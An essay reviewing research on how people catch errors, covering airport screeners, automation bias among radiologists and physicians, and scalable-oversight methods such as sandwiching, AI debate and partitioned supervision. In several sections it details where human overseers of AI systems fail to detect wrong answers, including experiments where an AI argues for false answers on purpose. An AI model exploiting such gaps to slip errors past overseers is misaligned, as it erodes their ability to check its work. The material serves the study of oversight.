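Airport security screeners encounter planted errors during their ordinary work, which peer reviewers almost never do. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The screener sees a message that it was a test if she flags it, or a message showing what she missed if she lets the bag through. She can get practice with immediate feedback for as long as she has the job, and her employer has a running record of her hit rate.

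Practice improves detection. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley and colleagues had volunteers search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. The volunteers became faster and better at telling bags with a knife from bags without one. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at scanning the bag. Their performance dropped when the researchers introduced knives of unfamiliar shapes.

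Working screeners may generalise better. In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners*, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) used projected threats to measure how computer-based training affected screeners' detection at work. Detection improved both for threats that had appeared in the training and for new ones. The new threats were still of the kind screeners learn to look for, so this is near transfer. It gives little reason to expect that someone trained on guns and knives would recognise a type of weapon they had never been shown.

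Real weapons are very rare in luggage, which makes them harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced this mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target among people who hardly ever see one. These people could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before.

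Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American screeners, who also detected threats better when threats were common. But a short block with feedback, in which half the images contained threats, improved their performance in a later block where threats were rare again.

The BMJ results probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary papers, because the test papers had unusually many. Each contained nine major errors, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the journal would not usually send such poor papers out for review. Some reviewers found the original articles, guessed that someone had corrupted them on purpose, and looked harder. Reviewers would not have that warning if an otherwise good paper contained one serious error.

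If reading works like visual search, overseers of a more reliable AI system will miss a larger share of its errors but let fewer through in total. At the volunteers' miss rates, an overseer checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 faulty ones if there were 500, and three if there were ten. A 50-fold drop in faulty outputs would therefore reduce misses only about 12-fold.

### Practice, feedback and known faults

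The BMJ reviewers had at most a day's workshop or a set of exercises to do at home, followed by months without further training. By contrast, screeners practise for as long as they do the job. Schroter and colleagues suspected the reviewers' training was too short, and pointed to earlier research linking long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. That research was observational, so the people who sought out such training may have been better reviewers anyway.

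The length of training can't be the whole explanation, because frame-of-reference training works in under an hour. Its aim is narrower, though. Trainees learn a few dimensions, hear the target score straight after rating, and usually take a test on the same dimensions soon afterwards. Feedback has helped peer reviewers less, but it was a different kind of feedback. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found no effect of training on the quality of reviews. The feedback it covered was a copy of the editor's rating of the review, which doesn't show reviewers which errors they missed.

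The tasks also differ. Screeners and the novices with the checklist looked for faults in predefined categories, while the BMJ reviewers had to look for anything wrong with a trial. No experiment has varied practice, feedback and the type of fault together across these fields, so we can't say how much each contributes.

The screeners' method is probably the one most worth copying for AI output when the types of fault are known. A company could plant a double-counted column in one of every fifty spreadsheets and tell the reviewer immediately whether she had caught it. It would also have to score her on sound spreadsheets, or she could do well by flagging everything. And it would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors, because a planted bug that a reviewer approves could end up in the product, whereas a screener's fictional gun disappears from the screen when the test ends.

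## Checking when the AI's answer is already in view

The BMJ's reviewers had to reach their own verdict on a paper, but an overseer often sees the AI system's verdict first, such as a proposed diagnosis or a suspicious patch marked on an X-ray. People tend to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. This is different from a lack of skill, because a doctor who would have diagnosed a patient correctly on her own may still accept a computer's wrong diagnosis.

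Advice from people can have the same effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The bias may therefore have less to do with awe of machines than with how people take advice when they are unsure.

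### Following bad advice and overlooking what the system missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as an AI code reviewer's advice to delete a necessary security check. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the system didn't alert her to it, such as a security hole that the AI reviewer passed over. Omission errors are harder to guard against, since nothing on the screen prompts her to look.

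Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), studied commission errors. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image appeared beside a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

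| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the cases where the AI rating was wrong. When the rating was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital with a fairly reliable system might not notice which of its radiologists could catch the system's mistakes.

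These figures don't measure how much harm the wrong ratings did, because Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the results with readings made without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, the right ratings raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make.

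*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied omission errors by comparing readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second with the tool compared with 0.47 without it.

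But the readers' false alarm rate also fell, from 79% to 61%, on the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, so they weren't just following it. They were less ready to recall patients in both sets of cases, so part of the drop in hits may come from a higher threshold for recall. The tool shows a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, none scored above 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without the tool, and only two did with it. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of a second viewing.

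Doctors can still do better with AI overall. Sánchez reports a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and the share of those 10 that readers catch falls by 32 percentage points. The readers miss about three more cancers, but they still find more overall if the tool helps them catch four more of the other 90.

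### Meeting failures in training

Once an answer is on the screen, people look at less of the evidence. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), measured this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the students' clicks recorded what they had checked.

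On average, the students looked at 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. The students who followed it had looked at 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, and those who didn't had looked at 89%. Most of the mistakes therefore came from not looking at the readings. But about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis, roughly three people, had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

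The experiment also tested a kind of training. Bahner and colleagues warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter went over which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row before it missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice.

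This is a large effect, even with only about ten students in each group. It had disappeared by the aid's second miss, when 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked the fault. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice, but learning that way doesn't help in a job where the first miss does the damage.

Practice with misses did not reduce commission errors, which were about equally common in both groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Distrust of one function didn't spread to the other, which is sensible because an aid can be bad at detecting faults and good at diagnosing them.

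Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. This is feasible for an aid with two functions, but a chatbot that summarises, calculates, cites sources and writes code can fail in many more ways, and a trainer can plant only the failures she knows about. The students also took the test on the same day as the practice, so we don't know whether they would still have been vigilant a month later.

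### Judging first

If seeing an answer cuts the search short, an overseer could search before she sees it. A study in *Nature Medicine* supports this, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, even among the physicians.

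The physicians' accuracy otherwise held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Among the public, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

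Software can require people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system in which the clinician and the AI each assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of both assessments. A checker who has already committed to a verdict can see exactly where the AI disagrees with her, and those points are worth checking more closely.

Judging first, though, means the overseer has to do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save her. That may be worth it for a mammogram that takes half a minute to read, but not for a program that would take her a month to write. It is also impossible if she could not have reached a verdict alone. None of these experiments tested a quicker version, in which she writes down, before opening the AI's answer, what a good answer must contain and which facts would prove it wrong.

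### The trial of AI-trained physicians

AI-literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work, how they fail and how to check them, is an obvious remedy for automation bias. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of this training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

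Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

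| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Only half the cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the reasoning score on the faulty cases must have been about 28 points lower.

As Sánchez puts it, the trial neither estimates the effect of AI-literacy training nor shows that training is ineffective. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the loss; if they would also have lost 14, it had no effect. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from the errors.

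To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, with both sound and faulty advice in each group. They would also need many more physicians. The preprint's 95% interval for the gap runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. At that precision, a trial with 88 physicians would have a good chance of detecting the effect only if training cut the gap by 11 or 12 points. A trial would need about 240 physicians to have the same chance of detecting a 7-point cut.

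The gap between the groups may also overstate automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases and the other group had it on only three. Physicians who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help than the comparison group. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), nevertheless treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger bias.

That help could raise scores a lot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, with 58 AI-trained physicians. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing 27.5 points on three of six cases would lower the average by almost 14 points, the whole gap that Qazi and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, because the two trials differ and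 the physicians with good advice scored much higher in one than in the other. Still, much of the gap could come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group, with no advice on the three altered cases, would have separated these two effects.

Training may not explain the 27.5 points, because neither the Pakistan trial nor an earlier one that found almost no benefit from AI compared trained with untrained physicians. In the earlier trial, as Sánchez describes it, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. But they did far better unaided than the physicians in Pakistan, so they had less to gain.

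A later trial changed what physicians saw instead of what they had learned. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That doesn't mean they had become more critical, because they may have switched from relying on one AI system to relying on three others. This would fail whenever the models all made the same mistake.

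### Teaching people where a system fails

General warnings have little effect. Most of the students Bahner and colleagues warned still overlooked the aid's first miss. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed newer studies of chatbots in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they covered. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't see it. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives no reason to check one over another.

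An introduction to the tool may even make performance worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe a field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task, which the AI model did not do well, was to recommend a course of action to a company based on interview comments and financial data. According to MIT Sloan, consultants with the model did 13 percentage points worse than those without it, and those who also had an overview of the model did 24 points worse.

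The overview therefore seems to have lowered scores by a further 11 points. Blanchard and colleagues classify it as training in prompt engineering, which teaches people to get good answers from a model, not to recognise bad ones. People who have just learned to use a tool well may expect more from it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends", though he inferred this from the scores, which don't measure it directly. The course in Pakistan taught both prompting and critical evaluation, and the two could have worked against each other.

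Telling people where a particular system goes wrong works better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who received short descriptions of an AI system's typical failures became better at catching its errors and at deciding when to rely on it. This held in all three kinds of task the study covered.

Mozannar and colleagues tried to have people work out such descriptions themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), the learner goes through nine examples chosen to show where the AI is stronger or weaker than she is. She answers each one or defers to the AI, then sees the true answer and the AI's. She also sees two similar examples and the words most typical of the group, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "flower" for questions about plants. Finally, she writes a sentence describing the group to help her decide when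 to defer next time. She might end up with a rule such as "trust it on plants, but not on films".

This approach resembles the way teachers use exemplars, except that the learner studies the AI's competence rather than the quality of the work. It provides the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but it works only if the errors fall into groups that people can recognise. If a model is wrong about one plant in twenty for no visible reason, no rule about plants will help. Someone also has to find the groups by checking the AI against known answers, and repeat the search whenever the company updates the model.

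### The cost of distrust

An overseer needs to reject an AI's bad advice and still accept its good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, and the researchers arranged for 80% of these to be right. Participants also judged some responses without AI, which provided a baseline error rate. On the responses that GPT-4 misjudged, tutors were wrong 52% of the time without its verdict and 66% with it. For non-tutors, the figures were 54% and 76%.

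The tutors seem more independent, but they also rejected more of the right advice. The table shows the results when participants saw GPT-4's verdict without an explanation. The rates for right advice follow from the other figures Chen and colleagues report. Here, d' measures how well participants told right advice from wrong.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | Overall accuracy |
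|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 79% | 66% | 0.4 | 70.3% |
| Non-tutors | 87% | 76% | 0.4 | 74.2% |

The two groups were equally bad at telling good advice from bad. The tutors were less willing to take any, and since most of it was good, they ended up less accurate. Following GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%, higher than either group. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than their juniors and did just as well when the rating was right, so their experience seems to have made them better at telling right ratings from wrong ones, not just less willing to accept them.

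A course to reduce automation bias could produce either result. If its designers test it only with wrong advice, as the BMJ tested its reviewers only with bad papers, they won't be able to tell which one it produced.

### Whether training can prevent the bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on pilots, control-room operators and other users of automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found it in teams, which weakens the case for adding a second reviewer, because two people who have both seen the same wrong answer are likely to miss the same error.

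Trials of debiasing training have had more encouraging results. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) and Sellier and colleagues (2019) taught people about common errors of judgement, such as looking mainly for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and found lasting gains. But these trials dealt with biases in people's own reasoning and did not test whether training made people less likely to accept a machine's wrong answer.

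The two conclusions can be reconciled, because training can be worthwhile even if the bias is not "prevented". Manzey himself was one of the researchers who had cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18% by letting students experience failures during practice. Training therefore had an effect, but it left some of the bias in place, since the same students later accepted the false diagnosis as often as everyone else.

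The cause of an error also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks to do at once. A lesson in reasoning might have helped the few students who looked at all the readings and still believed the aid. The rest had looked at too few readings to reason about, and a lighter workload might help them more than a course.

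## Judging work one could not have produced

The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings were trained to read the mammograms themselves, but an overseer who is less capable than the AI system has no answer of her own to check its output against. Education research rarely tests people in that position. The closest case it studies is students rating their teachers.

### Students rating their teachers

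A student who rates a chemistry lecturer usually couldn't have given the lectures herself, and she doesn't know what a better lecturer would have taught her. Universities still use average ratings when they decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, because they believe students learn more from teachers they rate highly.

Researchers test whether students' ratings of their lecturers reflect learning by comparing groups on large courses, where several lecturers teach in parallel. If ratings do reflect learning, the groups that give higher ratings should also do better in the exam. Cohen (1981) put the correlation at about 0.43, which would make ratings a fair guide to learning. But Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, concluded that ratings and learning are not related. According to Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that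 matters*, they attributed the earlier results to small samples and publication bias, and found little or no correlation in large studies.

Small studies could overstate the link between ratings and learning. With only ten groups of students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, while with a hundred groups 0.20 is enough. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those in which chance produced a large correlation. The average correlation in those studies will then be well above zero even if ratings are unrelated to learning.

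An experiment in introductory physics suggests why students might misjudge. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared active classes, in which students worked on problems, with lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. The content and handouts were identical, and each student took one class of each kind (Meristem, *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*). Students learned more in the active class but felt they had learned more in the lecture. According to a comment in *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), students may rate an amazing lecturer highly because they feel they are learning, even when they could have learned more another way.

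Student ratings have a reasonable defence. Lecturers who teach the same syllabus for the same exam may not differ much in how much their students learn, which would make a correlation between ratings and learning hard to find. Exams also miss some of what good teachers do, such as making students want to take another course. And students are well placed to report that a lecturer is inaudible or returns work late, so ratings can provide useful feedback and a warning that a class is going badly. The review *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* found no general consensus on whether the ratings are valid.

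Even on this defence, students can judge what they observe directly, but not how much they have learned. An overseer could similarly overestimate how well she understands a tax rule after reading an AI system's clear explanation of it. The comparison is limited, because students rate the teaching, not whether the chemistry is true, and they rarely receive training in how to do it.

### Putting a model between novices and experts

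Sandwiching tests weaker judges more directly. Novices work with a model's help, and experts mark the results. In the full design, the novices must judge both whether each answer is right and when the model has become reliable. The researchers want a method that works at the first attempt, because nobody will have expert answers to compare with once AI systems surpass the experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using a model now several generations old and an answer key instead of experts. Participants could only chat with the model. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task, but the researchers excluded the best performer from each because that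 person did far better unaided than the others and beat the model. The remaining four people per task each answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
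| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did much better than either alone, which encouraged researchers to think that ordinary conversation could be a starting point for oversight. But people were still unreliable with the model's help. When the combined vote on an MMLU question was at maximum confidence, the answer was wrong 19% of the time.

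Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they had the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend. Yet their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The questions covered so many subjects that participants could learn little about any one of them. The feedback doesn't seem to have made them much better at questioning the model either, though with only eight people we can't say much more.

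### Knowledge the model lacked

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the conversations and found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication by the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern makes the MMLU result less impressive, because if cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to lead to more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

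This evidence is indirect, because people also talk for longer about harder questions. But some arithmetic shows how much such a strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options:

alone: 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

Now suppose that instead of guessing she takes the model's answer, which is right 57.2% of the time:

with the model: 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

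Those are almost exactly the scores in the experiment, and in this calculation nobody catches the model in a mistake. The calculation assumes that she can tell which answers she knows, and that the model is as good on the questions she can't answer as on the rest, which is probably generous. The strategy also stops helping as models improve, because she adds nothing by answering the easy questions herself once a model knows everything she knows.

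The QuALITY result holds up better. The stories were on the screen, so participants could ask the model for a quotation and search for it in the text, which is a bounded check in Osano's sense. The reanalysis found no link between the length of these conversations and accuracy. But the participants could have answered most of the questions with half an hour's reading. Like an engineer with too much AI-written code to review, they lacked the time to do the work rather than the ability.

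### When the model knows more

Recchia and colleagues then tried to remove the participants' advantage by asking about subjects few of them knew: surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. They gave a probability for each option, talked to a chatbot, and then gave a new probability. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. (The methods name the chatbot as GPT-3.5, though another passage names GPT-4.)

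Everyone first took a tutorial, which lasted a median of 18 minutes and taught the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful. These included asking for specific facts, putting each option as a separate true-or-false question, and wiping the chatbot's memory and asking again to expose contradictions. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. But when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no difference.

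The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and people got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from its replies, so questioning corrected about one in five of the model's wrong answers. That is an achievement for people who knew nothing about the subject, but it depends on the model contradicting itself.

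Everyone took the tutorial, so the study can't show whether it helped. But even after this short course in questioning a chatbot, people were no more accurate than the chatbot.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The second study gave people far more time and let them check the model's answers against other sources. In it, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

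In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4's explanation was that the first means cry and the second scream. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them test its answer. The first question here was what each word means exactly, which anyone could look up in a Lojban dictionary.

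The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and neither group beat the model. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. For the remaining 39, the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each right answer, and the difference disappeared. The lists themselves may have been part of the problem, since subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

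More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Bad luck can do this to anyone in a single case. Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true, and a right answer rests on ten true ones. A checker who is 75% sure of an answer verifies three claims picked at random. If the answer is wrong, she has a 30% chance of hitting the false claim and rejecting it. Otherwise she finds three true claims, and should now be 81% sure of a wrong answer:

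0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.81

But her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because she sometimes finds the false claim. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim behind it. This is plausible, but the experiment had no randomised group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, and misleading web pages could have had a similar effect.

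Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, so GPT-4's help had not made the others noticeably more accurate. But these ten were not randomly assigned, and they are too few for a precise comparison.

### Letting two systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. A weak judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an answer herself, because the opposing system wins by pointing it out.

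In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of a debate over where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can settle the matter just by looking up how long an expedited one takes.

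Irving and Askell also tried a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If the liar claims that a floppy ear is pointed, the honest player can ask what lies beside it and keep narrowing the dispute until a single pixel can settle it. Honest players usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell did not count this as strong evidence, partly because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly and an AI system may not.

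In another informal debate, about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. Irving and Askell expect a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone points it out to reach better answers through debate than alone, while a judge who clings to the bias may do worse.

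*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

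| Human judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and consultancy produced none. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its judges would have improved by almost nine points if they had guessed at random after the debate. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68% and includes chance.

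Other results in the study make it more likely that debate did help. In another experiment, judges were right 63% of the time after reading a debate and 62% of the time after then discussing it in groups. The discussion didn't improve accuracy, which favours having several people judge separately and then counting their votes. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three times in four, though only 28% of the judgements were that confident. An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second opinion.

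A person who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. At work, a good model is right far more often than that, so always accepting its answer is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a modern model arguing for the answer it would have given anyway. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't make that comparison either.

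When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would save time, but the model wouldn't reliably get the same benefit from debate.

Debate may also help a judge less as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the scaling experiments that Engels reported. Among the four games tested, debate gave the weaker overseer the best chance of success at a given gap in ability, but the overseer's chances fell in all four as the other system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues add that stronger judges in those debates may have won because they already knew the answers, not because they were better at evaluating arguments.

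### Critiques and divided expertise

A model can also help more simply, by listing the faults in an answer for the person to check. Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is often much easier than finding it. All 260 readers of the stem-cell paper missed the heart-failure class of −24.8, but almost any of them could have confirmed the mistake if someone had noted in the margin that the scale runs from 1 to 4. In the version that Bowman and colleagues describe, people also train the model that writes the critiques, and use its critiques to supervise the main model. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) as early evidence that models can help people with hard tasks of this kind.

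The lists of research questions in Recchia's second study were similar to this idea, and they failed. But with a question such as "What is the exact translation of *klaku*?", the checker still has to find the fault, whereas with a critique the checker is told that the translation is wrong and why. We can therefore learn little about critiques from this failure. A fair test of critiques would include sound answers as well as faulty ones.

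Another approach is to divide the work among people who each know part of the subject. A cardiologist may not know which disease a patient has, but she may be sure that it is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. If she says no, the option is ruled out, even if nobody knows which of the others is right.

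Suppose each question has four options, and the AI system picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time. When it is wrong, it could have picked any of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of them at random. It will therefore collide with her verdict in only a third of its errors. That means it is wrong 30% of the time and right 70%. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that avoid the ruled-out option:

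accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7. But each verdict carries less information than a full answer, so researchers would need almost four times as many verdicts to estimate an accuracy of 70% as precisely as they could with full answers.

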